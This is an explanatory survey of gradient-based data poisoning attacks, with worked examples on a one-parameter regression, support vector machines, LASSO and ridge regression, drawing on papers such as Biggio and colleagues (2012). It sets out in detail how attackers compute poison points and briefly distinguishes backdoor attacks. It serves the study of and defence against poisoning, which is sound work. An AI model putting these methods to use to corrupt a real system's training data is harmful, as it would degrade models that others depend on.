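# Data poisoning by gradient-based and meta-learning methods

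## What a poisoning attack is and how it becomes an optimisation problem

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds examples to a model's training data, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker chose. Each added or altered example is called a poison point, and the poisoning ratio is the share of the training set made up of poison points.

The earliest known poisoning attack dates from 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) traces poisoning from that case through spam filters in 2008 to image classifiers, text models, and medical and financial data. Attackers can attempt poisoning wherever a system learns from data supplied by strangers. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning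 Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online tool that checks PDF files for malware and lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts. A malicious user could gradually degrade the tool by disputing correct verdicts.

An attacker can make poison points by hand, for instance by putting wrong labels on ordinary examples. Gradient-based and meta-learning methods compute them instead. They treat the victim's training as a function from data to a model, and search for data that make the model perform as badly as possible overall, or give a wrong output on one chosen input.

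### What training does

A training set is a list of examples, each with features and a label. The features are numbers that describe the example, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the presence of certain words in an email. The label is the answer the model should give. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and training adjusts the parameters to make the loss over the training set small. Most training procedures use the gradient, the list of derivatives showing how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. They repeatedly move the parameters a small step against the gradient, which lowers the loss.

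When the labels are classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, the trained model divides the space of possible features into regions. The decision boundary is the border where the predicted class changes. When the labels are quantities, the task is regression, and the model is a line or surface through the data.

One of the simplest models that can be poisoned is y = wx, with one feature x and one parameter w. Suppose the clean training points are (1,1) and (2,2), and the loss is the sum of squared errors. Training gives w = 1, which fits both points exactly. The slope w depends on the training points, so anyone who can add a point can change it.

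### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Researchers describe an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities in a threat model. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy across the test data until the system is of little use. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs while the model works normally on the rest. Defenders can usually detect a successful indiscriminate attack from routine accuracy figures, as NIST points out, but they may miss a targeted one. When there are more than two classes, Muñoz-González and colleagues also distinguish attackers who will accept any wrong answer from those who want a particular one, such as handwritten 8s read as 3s.

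Evasion and backdoor attacks are easily confused with these. In an evasion attack, the model is trained on clean data and the attacker changes the input at test time, for example by altering a malware file until the detector passes it. A backdoor attack begins with poisoned training data, but the model misbehaves only on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so the attacker must also put the trigger into the test input. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The terms vary between sources. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, contrasts "targeted backdoor poisoning" with untargeted degradation, whereas a targeted attack in the sense used here needs no trigger and leaves the chosen input unchanged.

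An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from complete to very limited. Muñoz-González and colleagues list four things an attacker might know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with its loss, and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four has perfect knowledge, and NIST calls such an attack white-box. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful because it gives the worst case, and a defence that withstands the worst case also withstands the others. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the attacker also knows the parameter values at every training iteration and can therefore change objective during training.

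An attacker who lacks the training data can collect similar data, and one who does not know the victim's algorithm can train a surrogate model, craft poison points on it, and hope that they also work on the real target. Success against a model other than the one the points were crafted on is called transfer. Knowledge of the test inputs also matters. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) observe in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, that attacks built around specific test inputs should not be expected to work on others, even in the same class.

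Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker can change. Some attackers can only add points, while others can alter or replace points that the victim has already collected. *Exact Certification* treats one case in which each change to a point must stay within a bound and another in which the attacker may replace points with arbitrary ones. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker of a regression model may only shift the numerical labels of real points, with a cap on the total shift.

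An attacker who can add training data may not control its labels. In malware detection, for example, an attacker can submit files, but antivirus engines label them. A clean-label attack works within this restriction by making small changes to the features of its poison points, which keep labels that a human would call correct. Cinà and colleagues note that researchers studying indiscriminate clean-label attacks on neural networks have assumed that the attacker controls a high fraction of the training set. They call this setting very demanding, since any one contributor would supply only a small share of data gathered from many.

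In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training examples, at random or by choice, and leaves their features alone. This takes little effort and needs no knowledge of the model, though NIST warns that an indiscriminate attack of this kind may need a large percentage of poison points. Cinà and colleagues report that choosing the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard (nobody knows an algorithm for it that stays fast as the data grow), so attackers settle for approximations. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker changes only labels, only features, or both. Regression has no other class to flip to, so the attacker needs a rule for choosing the new value. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) used a rule for inverting the numerical label when it adapted an earlier attack on classifiers as its baseline, and then let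 the optimiser adjust label and features together.

### The problem in symbols

Write D for the clean training set, P for the poison points, V for a set of clean examples held out from training, and θ for the model's parameters. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise over P: A(V, θ*)

subject to: θ* minimises L(D ∪ P, θ) over θ

Here L is the loss that the victim minimises in training, and A is the loss by which the attacker judges the outcome. The attacker chooses the poison points that maximise the loss on held-out clean data, given that the victim's parameters result from training on the clean and poisoned data together. Usually P must also lie in a set of permitted manipulations, which defines what the attacker can do. The restrictions on P can include a cap on the number of points, a range for each feature and a maximum change per image.

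Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation is nested inside another. The attacker solves the outer problem and the victim solves the inner one. P affects A only through θ*, so the attacker can raise the loss on V only by changing what training produces. The form has been stable for years, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the same two lines, with training and validation loss, as a test problem for a new optimiser.

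The formula covers both indiscriminate and targeted attacks. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) switches between them by changing the set on which A is measured, using a validation set that represents the clean data for an indiscriminate attack and a handful of chosen points for a targeted one. To make the model give a specific wrong answer, the attacker puts the desired labels on the chosen points and minimises the loss instead of maximising it. Adding the ordinary loss on V to that sum keeps the model accurate everywhere else.

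The choice of D reflects what the attacker knows. An attacker who has only surrogate data uses it in place of D, and θ* then describes the surrogate model. The solution is optimal against the surrogate, but the attacker can only hope it works well against the victim. Even with perfect knowledge, the attacker's own score overstates the damage because the poisoning points were tuned on V. Careful experiments therefore report the damage on a third dataset, used in neither training nor the attack.

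A is nearly always a smooth loss rather than a count of errors, because the count stays flat while a point moves a little and then jumps, which leaves an optimiser with no useful gradient. The substitution usually does little harm, but the loss can rise without a similar rise in errors. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) had their attacker maximise the loss on the clean training points of a spam dataset. As the number of poison points rose from 5 to 20 per cent of the number of clean points, the loss rose from about 908 to 998, but most of the fall in test accuracy had already happened at 5 per cent.

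### One poison point, worked through

Return to the line y = wx and the clean points (1,1) and (2,2). Let the attacker add one point whose label is fixed at −2 and whose feature x is free. Fixing the label and optimising one point at a time is a common simplification, which Muñoz-González and colleagues adopt from earlier attacks. Least squares gives the slope as the sum of feature times label, divided by the sum of squared features:

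w(x) = (5 − 2x) / (5 + x²)

In the first attack, label flipping, the attacker copies (2,2), reverses the sign of the label and adds (2,−2). The slope drops from 1 to 1/9, so the model still predicts larger values of y for larger x, but only slightly larger. The squared error on the two clean points, 5(1 − w)², rises from zero to 3.95.

The attacker can now move x. At x = 2 the derivative of w is −22/81, or about −0.27, so increasing x lowers the slope further. The slope w reaches zero at x = 2.5 and then turns negative. It is lowest, at about −0.17, when x is about 5.85, and the error on the clean points is then 6.85. The model now predicts that y falls as x grows, whereas the flipped copy only weakened the slope.

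The best point lies at 5.85 and not further out because moving it outwards has two opposing effects. The formula is a weighted average of slope 1, which fits the clean points and has weight 5, and slope −2/x, which fits the poison point and has weight x². As x grows, the poison point gains weight, but the slope that fits it gets flatter because its label stays at −2. Up to 5.85 the added weight has the larger effect on the average, and after that the flattening does.

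Often the attacker cannot go that far. Suppose the victim discards any point with x above 3. The best permitted choice is then x = 3, where w is −1/14, or about −0.07. With a limit below 2.5, the attacker could not reverse the slope at all. Attacks on larger models are limited in the same way. In the experiment on artificial data in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), the optimised point for a linear classifier moved to the corner of the allowed box and stopped there. This case was more extreme than the line example because the error surface had no peak, so only the box kept the point from moving away indefinitely. For linear regression, *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) notes that an optimal solution still exists when the feature must stay within the permitted range.

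The example has a poisoning ratio of one third, which few real attackers could reach, so the directions of these effects are more likely to hold in real attacks than their sizes. The effects also depend heavily on the threat model. An attacker who could replace (2,2) with (2,−2), rather than add the flipped copy beside it, would get a slope of −0.6 without any optimisation, which is far worse for the victim than the slope from the best point anyone could add with that label. Researchers have since made many comparisons between optimised points and flipped labels, but these are only informative if both attackers have the same powers.

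### Why the problem is hard

For a straight line through the origin, a formula gives the trained parameter for every position of the poison point. Almost no model of practical interest has such a formula, so the attacker must add each candidate point and retrain the model to learn its effect. Biggio and colleagues could plot the whole error surface for their artificial data because it had two features, but they still had to train a new classifier for each location plotted. An image of a handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so trying only ten brightness levels for each pixel would take 10^784 training runs. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore rule out black-box search, which tries candidates and uses only the resulting loss, as too computationally demanding.

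The outer problem is also non-convex, so a search can stop at a local maximum when a higher error is possible elsewhere, and the result can depend on where the search starts. This happens even in the line example, which has one feature, one parameter and a convex training problem with an exact solution. If the attacker starts at x = 2 and always moves in the direction that increases the error on the clean points, the search ends at x = 5.85 with an error of 6.85. Starting at x = −1, it ends at about x = −0.85, where the slope is 1.17 and the error is only 0.15. Starting at x = −3, x decreases without limit and the error gradually approaches 5.

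Certifying that an attack is the best possible one is even harder. Costa and colleagues studied logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in almost the same set-up as the running example, with labels fixed in advance and features free to vary within a box. They rewrote the problem so that its only non-convex parts are products of two bounded variables, and gave a global solver one hour per case. The new form produced much tighter upper limits on the damage than the old one, but the results also illustrate how hard it is to certify optimality. For ridge regression, a penalised form of linear regression, they report that earlier work solved only toy examples to global optimality.

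A local solution can be enough to harm the victim's model. Using a local solver with five random starts and a budget of 5 per cent of the clean points, Costa and colleagues lowered mean test accuracy by 26 percentage points on the spam data, 13 on a set of banknote measurements and 1.4 on breast cancer data. These figures compare a poisoned model with a clean one, rather than with a model given the same number of flipped or random points, so they show the harm but not how much of it came from the optimisation.

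Placing several poison points is harder than placing one because their effects interact. The attacker can place them one by one, in small batches or all together. The greedy method, which places each point as well as possible and then leaves it fixed, takes less computation but can miss the best combination. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies a regression fitted to a sorted set of whole-number keys, and proves that the best position for a single poison point is always right next to an existing key, which reduces the search to a short list. In its example with two points, the greedy method chose 12 and then 10, whereas the best pair was 37 and 38. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to make several passes over the points, adjusting each in turn while keeping the others fixed.

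A neural network's training loss has many minima, so "the parameters that minimise L" does not specify a single model, and the attacker has to judge poison points by the parameters that a training run actually reaches. For linear classifiers, however, *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) found settings in which an attacker can poison the model effectively without solving a bilevel problem.

When the extra effort is justified, attackers use a derivative instead of blind search. If they know how their loss changes as a poison point moves, they can shift the point in the direction that helps most, retrain, and repeat. This derivative, taken through training, is called the hypergradient. The chain rule gives it as a combination of the parameters' effect on the attacker's loss, which is routine to compute, and the poison point's effect on the trained parameters, which is harder. *Data Poisoning Attacks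 on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) identifies this second effect as the source of the whole problem's difficulty. In the line example above, the second effect was −22/81. For other models, attackers obtain it either from the conditions that hold at the training optimum (implicit differentiation) or by writing out training steps and differentiating through them (unrolling).

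## 2012: gradient ascent against support vector machines

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues used implicit differentiation to compute poison points for support vector machines, then among the most popular classifiers in security software. Earlier poisoning research had dealt mainly with spam filters and simple anomaly detectors. Some of these respond to new data so simply that researchers could find the best poison points without a hypergradient.

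SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked it with spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. One word's score does not affect another's, and adding a word can only help the attacker, so the best attack email contains every word the victim's mail might use. With an English dictionary as the word list, adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 training messages made the filter useless. The attack emails were very long, however, and 204 of them contained about seven times as many words as all the original messages combined.

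*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies an anomaly detector that is simpler still. It keeps the average of recent data and raises an alarm for anything further than a fixed distance from it. To get a malicious input accepted, the attacker adds points in the direction of that input, just inside the permitted distance, and each one moves the average a little closer to the input. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a more elaborate detector of unusual traffic in backbone networks.

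A support vector machine is harder to poison by reasoning alone, because its parameters solve an optimisation problem. Moving one training point can change how much influence many other points have.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It gives each input x a score

f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per feature and b, the bias, is a constant. The model predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the decision boundary is where the score is zero. Many boundaries may separate the same training data. The SVM chooses the one that leaves the greatest distance to the nearest training points, and this distance is the margin. By convention the nearest points have scores of exactly +1 and −1, which makes the margin equal to 1/‖w‖. A wide margin therefore means a small w.

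Real classes often overlap, so the SVM also has to tolerate some points inside the margin or on the wrong side. It charges for them with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where y is the point's label. A positive example with a score of 2 costs nothing. With a score of 0.4 it is still on the correct side but costs 0.6, and with a score of −1 it costs 2. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

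where the constant C sets how heavily the losses count against a wide margin.

At the minimum, w is a weighted sum of the training points, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. The number αᵢ is the dual weight of point i, and it measures how strongly the point pulls on the boundary. Every dual weight lies between 0 and C, and the total over the positive examples equals the total over the negative ones. The training points fall into three groups:

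- Reserve points lie beyond the margin on the correct side, with y f(x) > 1. Their dual weight is 0, and removing one would not change the model.
- Margin points lie exactly on the edge of the margin, with y f(x) = 1. Their dual weights usually lie strictly between 0 and C.
- Error points have y f(x) < 1 and a dual weight of C. As Cauwenberghs and Poggio, in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, point out, the model does not necessarily misclassify them, since some are on the correct side but too close to the boundary.

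### How the model responds to a small move

The attacker adds one poison point x_c with a fixed label y_c, and wants to place it so that the retrained SVM has the largest possible hinge loss on a set of validation points:

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Substituting the weighted sum for w gives the score of a validation point as

f(xₖ) = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ K(xⱼ, xₖ) + b

where the sum runs over all training points, including the poison point, and K(xⱼ, xₖ) is for now just the dot product xⱼ·xₖ. Moving the poison point changes this score in three ways. It changes the poison point's own term directly, it changes the dual weights of other points, and it changes the bias. The direct change is easy to calculate, but the other two depend on how training reacts.

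Biggio and colleagues find that reaction from the conditions that hold at the optimum. If the move is small enough, no point changes group. Reserve points keep a dual weight of 0 and error points keep a dual weight of C, so only the margin points' dual weights and the bias can respond. The score of each margin point must stay at +1 or −1, and the totals of the dual weights for the two classes must stay equal. Writing a prime for the derivative with respect to one feature of the poison point, these requirements become

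Σⱼ αⱼ′ yⱼ K(xⱼ, xᵢ) + b′ = −α_c y_c K(x_c, xᵢ)′   for every margin point i

Σⱼ αⱼ′ yⱼ = 0

where both sums run over the margin points. With s margin points there are s + 1 equations and s + 1 unknowns, and all the equations are linear, so ordinary matrix algebra gives the answer. The derivative of the attacker's objective is then

L′ = −Σₖ yₖ [ Σⱼ αⱼ′ yⱼ K(xⱼ, xₖ) + α_c y_c K(x_c, xₖ)′ + b′ ]

with the outer sum over the validation points whose hinge loss is above zero. The paper prints the final formula without the leading minus sign, and anyone who implements it literally would move the point in the direction that lowers the loss.

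Only the right-hand side of the linear equations changes from one feature to the next. For an image with 784 pixels, the attacker can therefore invert a single matrix, whose size depends on the number of margin points, and reuse the inverse for every pixel. Estimating the same gradient by changing each pixel slightly and retraining would take 784 more training runs.

The technique comes from Cauwenberghs and Poggio, who used it to train SVMs one example at a time. They raised the dual weight of a new point gradually from zero and adjusted the weights of the margin points so that every earlier point still satisfied its optimality condition. Biggio and colleagues varied the position of a point instead of its weight. Later attacks on linear and logistic regression used the same idea with the optimality conditions of those models.

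### A small example

For example, training an SVM with C = 1 on positive examples at (1,0) and (0.5,1) and a negative example at (−1,0) gives w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0, with all three points on the margin. If an attacker adds a copy of (0.5,1) labelled −1, the two points at (0.5,1) both become error points with a dual weight of 1. Their contributions to w cancel, and w changes to (1,0). The model still gives the genuine example a score of 0.5 and classifies it correctly.

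The attacker can now move the poison point. The margin points (1,0) and (−1,0) must keep their scores of 1 and −1, which fixes the first component of w at 1 and the bias at 0. If the attacker moves the poison point to the right, the dual weights of the margin points rise to compensate, and the boundary doesn't move. If the attacker moves it up by a distance δ, nothing compensates, and w becomes (1, −δ). A positive validation point at (0.5,1) then has a hinge loss of 0.5 + δ, so the gradient points straight up. Once δ exceeds 0.5, the model misclassifies that point. As in the regression example, the flipped copy weakens the model, and optimising its position reverses the model's prediction.

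The formula holds only until δ reaches about 0.82. There the tilted boundary gives the poison point a score of −1, which agrees with its label, so the point moves from the error group to the margin group and its dual weight starts to fall. An attacker who relied on the formula and moved the point up by 2 in one step would expect w = (1, −2), but retraining gives w = (1, −0.5). The damage is greatest at δ ≈ 0.82, which a large step overshoots.

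The same problem affects the general formula, which treats the poison point's dual weight as constant. This treatment is exact while the poison point is an error point. If it becomes a margin point, its weight changes as it moves, and if it becomes a reserve point, its weight is zero and the gradient vanishes.

### Kernels

An SVM with the score w·x + b can only have a straight boundary (a flat one when there are more than two features). To get a curved boundary, it can first map each input x to a longer list of features φ(x), which might include squares and products of the original ones, and separate the classes there. Training and prediction use the mapped data only through dot products, so they don't require computing φ(x), which may be slow or impossible. They only require a kernel, a function K(x, z) that returns the dot product of φ(x) and φ(z).

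The attack adapts easily to different kernels because the poison point's position enters the equations above only through the derivative of K(x_c, ·). For a new kernel, the attacker only has to replace the kernel values and work out one new derivative. The table gives the kernels in the form used in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a book chapter that restates and extends the 2012 attack.

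| Kernel | K(xᵢ, x_c) | Derivative with respect to x_c |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | xᵢ·x_c | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (xᵢ·x_c + R)^d | d (xᵢ·x_c + R)^(d−1) xᵢ |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²) | 2γ K(xᵢ, x_c) (xᵢ − x_c) |

R, d and γ are constants chosen by whoever trains the SVM. The RBF (radial basis function) kernel measures how similar two points are. It equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move far apart, and its derivative also fades with distance. The gradient is therefore almost zero for a poison point far from all the other data. The linear kernel's derivative is the same wherever the poison point is.

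These derivatives are taken with respect to the original features, such as pixels, so each step directly produces a new input. According to the 2012 paper, earlier attacks on non-linear kernel methods, including Kloft and Laskov's, could construct their points only in the space φ maps to. This is a serious limitation because an attacker has to submit an actual image or file and may have no way to find one that φ maps to the desired point. Much later, researchers used the neural tangent kernel, a kernel approximation to neural networks, to poison whole training sets.

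### The algorithm

The attack runs as a loop:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy a point from the class under attack and give the copy the other label.
3. Add the copy to the training data and update the SVM.
4. Compute the gradient of the validation loss and move the poison point a small fixed distance in that direction.
5. Update the SVM again, and repeat until the loss stops rising by more than a set threshold.

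The starting point has to lie well inside the region of its original class. If it is too close to examples of its new class, it may become a reserve point during the search. It would then have no influence on the model and no gradient to follow, so the search would stop.

Biggio and colleagues move the poison point in many tiny steps. Optimisers commonly try several step lengths and keep the best, but here each trial would require a new SVM solution, which can take a lot of computation for large steps. After each tiny step, the incremental method of Cauwenberghs and Poggio updates the existing solution without training from scratch. That method can calculate how far a dual weight may change before some point switches group. Biggio and colleagues had no equivalent calculation for how far the poison point may move, and left finding the largest safe step to future work.

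"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" describes the error surface for the linear kernel as unbounded, so it halts the search when the attack point gets too far from the training data. "Unbounded" is too strong if it refers to the loss, because the penalty on w keeps the loss bounded: training never produces a w whose penalty alone exceeds the value of the training objective at w = 0 and b = 0. But the best position for the attack point may still be far outside the range of plausible data. The 2014 chapter handles this by setting a lower and upper limit for each feature and moving the point back to the limit whenever a step crosses it.

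### Tests on artificial data and handwritten digits

The first test used two overlapping clouds of points in the plane, drawn from Gaussian distributions centred at (−1.5,0) and (1.5,0). Each class had 25 training points and 500 validation points. The attacker started with a random positive point and relabelled it as negative. In the plots by Biggio and colleagues, the search with the linear kernel ended in a corner of the permitted box. With the RBF kernel, it found a good local maximum of the hinge loss inside the plotted area, where the classification error was also highest. The maps of hinge loss and classification error looked much alike, which supports using the smooth loss as a stand-in for counting mistakes.

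The second test used MNIST digits in three pairs: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each SVM had a linear kernel and only 100 training images, and the attacker used another 500 images for validation. In the runs shown in the paper, adding one optimised image to the training set raised the test error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent.

Each search began with a flipped copy, so the error at the first step measures the effect of a single flipped label. The optimised point raised the error far more. The attack also blurred each digit towards the class named by its false label. The lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter, the bottom of a 9 labelled as an 8 became rounder, and a ring of noise appeared around a 4 labelled as a 0.

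The 2014 chapter explains that, for each single-point run, the researchers repeated the search from five starting points and kept the best outcome. When they averaged over many random training sets without restarts, the attacker needed to control at least 4 to 6 per cent of the training data to reach an error of 15 to 20 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 survey, still presents the SVM attack as one in which a single sample is enough for considerable damage, and does not mention the restarts. Four to six poison points among roughly a hundred is still a small number, but it is a better guide to what the method typically achieves.

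The restarts also affect the comparison with label flipping, because the baseline is one randomly chosen flip rather than the most harmful one available. The improvement within each run is real, since the flipped copy and the optimised point were tested with the same training data. But with only 100 training images, an attacker able to retrain the SVM could test a flipped copy of every image and keep the most harmful one. Other researchers later optimised which labels to flip in SVM training data, which is a more demanding comparison.

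Small training sets probably made the attack look stronger too. One point among 100 can have a large effect on the boundary, and its dual weight cannot exceed C however many clean points pull the boundary the other way. The error rates varied widely between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small training and validation sets. They did not test the attack on larger sets, so the experiments show that the gradient finds harmful positions but give little evidence of how much harm the same poisoning ratio would do to an SVM trained on thousands of images.

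When the attacker had several points to place, the algorithm optimised them greedily, one after another. Biggio and colleagues suggested moving all the points at once and choosing their starting positions jointly, but left both for future work.

### What the attacker needs

These experiments assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, which Biggio and colleagues accept is generally unrealistic. They suggest that a real attacker could instead collect similar data and use a surrogate model. In network intrusion detection, for example, an attacker may be able to record traffic of the kind the detector learns from. The 2014 chapter repeats the suggestion but leaves testing it to future work, so neither study shows whether the poison points transfer from a surrogate to the real model.

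The attack also requires the poison point to have a wrong label, which the attacker may be unable to arrange. A spammer, for instance, cannot make users mark a message as legitimate. A labeller might likewise label the optimised digits correctly, although their growing resemblance to the false class could make a mistake more likely. The algorithm does not optimise for this, since its objective contains only the validation loss.

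Turning the optimised features back into a real object can also be difficult. For digits this is simple because the features are the pixels. But a spam filter may count words, rescale the counts and discard some of them, so there may be no email that produces the exact numbers the attacker wants. Biggio and colleagues left this problem open as well.

In 2014, Biggio and colleagues proposed studying SVMs with a bounded loss, such as the ramp loss, as a defence. The hinge loss keeps growing as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, whereas the ramp loss levels off, which limits how much any single point can affect training. However, a bounded loss makes the training problem non-convex and therefore harder to solve.

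## 2015 to 2018: attacks on linear, logistic and regression models

In 2015 two papers showed that the calculation for support vector machines was one case of a method that works for any model whose training problem is smooth and has a single minimum. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) derived the method for a broad family of learners. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) applied it to three kinds of penalised linear regression. Attacks on ordinary regression followed, along with defences that filter the training data and attacks built to pass those filters.

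### Implicit differentiation

When training has reached the minimum of the loss L, the gradient of L with respect to the parameters w is zero:

∂L/∂w = 0

This is the stationarity condition. (If the training problem has constraints, the equivalent is a longer set of conditions, called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions.) If L is convex, any w that satisfies the condition solves the training problem. The attacker can therefore replace the training problem with this equation, which turns the bilevel problem into a single optimisation with a constraint.

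Now suppose the attacker moves one feature x of the poison point slightly. The move changes the gradient, and retraining changes w until the gradient is zero again. The two effects must cancel:

∂²L/∂w∂x + H (dw/dx) = 0

so

dw/dx = −H⁻¹ (∂²L/∂w∂x)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the parameters. It measures how steeply the loss rises when the parameters leave the minimum, and so how firmly the data hold them in place. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂w∂x measures how hard the moving point pushes on them. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient, where A is the attacker's objective:

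dA/dx = −(∂²L/∂w∂x)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∂A/∂w)

The line y = wx gives a check, again with clean points (1,1) and (2,2) and a poison point (x,−2). Take L as half the sum of squared errors, which has the same minimum as the full sum. Then

∂L/∂w = (5 + x²)w − 5 + 2x

The Hessian is 5 + x², and the mixed derivative is 2xw + 2. At x = 2 the trained slope is 1/9, so the Hessian is 9 and the mixed derivative is 22/9. Minus the mixed derivative divided by the Hessian is −22/81, or about −0.27. Differentiating the explicit formula for w gave the same value earlier, but this calculation required only the trained slope at the current position.

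The attacker's objective is the error on the clean points, 5(1 − w)², whose derivative with respect to w is −80/9 at this slope. Multiplying by −22/81 gives a hypergradient of about 2.41. Moving the poison point from 2 to 2.1 should therefore raise the error by about 0.24, and after retraining the error does rise from 3.95 to 4.19.

The method requires an invertible Hessian H. In a regression with more features than examples and no penalty, many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so H has no inverse. A penalty of ½λ‖w‖² fixes this by adding λ to each diagonal entry of H. It also makes the parameters respond less to any one point, an effect that has to be considered when judging the attacks.

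### Steering a model towards chosen parameters

Mei and Zhu came to poisoning from machine teaching, which studies how a teacher who knows exactly how a student learns should choose the examples. Their attacker wants the trained model to reach a target set of parameters, not simply to make errors. The attacker minimises the sum of the distance between the trained parameters and the target and an effort term, which measures how far the training data have moved. In the experiments the attacker may alter every training point, which is much more powerful than adding a few. The effort term replaces a limit on the number of points.

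In one experiment, Mei and Zhu tried to make an SVM trained on 1,600 wines judge quality by alcohol content alone. The gradient method reached this target with an effort of 370, while a simpler rule that moved each wine to the nearest point where the target model had no loss on it needed 515. In another, they tried to make a logistic regression spam filter ignore the word "credit". The gradient method needed an effort of 232, while deleting the word from every email needed 390. These comparisons show that the gradient method finds changes that require less effort, but not how much an attacker could achieve with a small share of the data.

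The third experiment used records of ice on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000, in which the number of frozen days falls by about 0.1 a year. The attacker wanted to hide this trend by changing the counts. This needed no gradient, because the slope in least squares is a linear function of the labels (here, the counts), so the best attack has an exact formula. The formula depends on how the attacker measures effort. The attacker alters almost every year a little if effort is the sum of squared changes, but only one year if it is the sum of absolute changes.

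With a slope of exactly −0.1, the first attack changes no year by more than five days. The second needs less change in total but would be easier to detect, because anyone plotting the data would notice the roughly 170 frozen days it adds to a single winter.

### LASSO, ridge regression and malware

Xiao and colleagues attacked methods that choose which features a model uses. LASSO fits a linear model with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drops many features by setting their weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights, which shrinks the weights but usually removes none. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

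LASSO's absolute-value penalty has no derivative at zero, which is a problem for a method based on derivatives. The stationarity condition supplies the missing value, because the penalty's slope must balance the slope of the squared error at the optimum. A weight that LASSO has set to zero normally stays there if the poison point moves only slightly, so an exact calculation would include only the selected features. The linear system that Xiao and colleagues print for LASSO instead treats every weight as changing when the point moves. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* deals with such cases in general. It smooths penalties like the absolute value and losses like the hinge loss, derives a gradient that exists almost everywhere, and gives conditions under which solutions of the smoothed problem approach stationary points of the original.

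Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments on PDF files, about half of them malicious, described by how often each of 114 keywords occurred. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 and averaged the results over five repetitions. When the attacker added 75 points, making up 20 per cent of the training set, LASSO's test error rose from about 2 to 20 per cent. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Randomly chosen training files with flipped labels did far less damage than the optimised points.

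Two changes from 2012 made these results more informative. The attacker made several passes over the poison points instead of placing them greedily. Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who lacked the victim's training data and crafted the points on 300 other files. The damage was much the same, so the points transferred. Biggio and colleagues had suggested this but not tested it. The test was an easy one, however, because the 300 files came from the same collection as the victim's data and the attacker knew the features and the learning method.

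The attack also disrupted feature selection. Xiao and colleagues compared the highest-weighted features before and after poisoning, using an index that equals 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. For LASSO, the index fell close to zero with less than 5 per cent of poison points. They concluded that the attacker can almost arbitrarily control feature selection, but the index shows only that the poisoned model's features no longer resembled the clean model's. Control would also require the ability to make the model select particular features, which this attack did not try to do.

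### The cost of the Hessian

In the line example, the Hessian is a single number. A model with d parameters has a Hessian with d² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to d³. For 1,000 parameters, the Hessian has a million entries and inverting it takes roughly a billion operations, which a laptop can manage. For a million parameters, the matrix alone would take up about 4 terabytes.

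Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, describe the standard remedy, which is to avoid computing the inverse at all. The attacker first solves

H v = ∂A/∂w

for the vector v, and then computes the hypergradient as −(∂²L/∂w∂x)ᵀ v. The equation for v does not involve the poison point's features individually, so one solution serves for every feature of every poison point. In the line example, v is −80/81, and multiplying by −22/9 gives 2.41 again.

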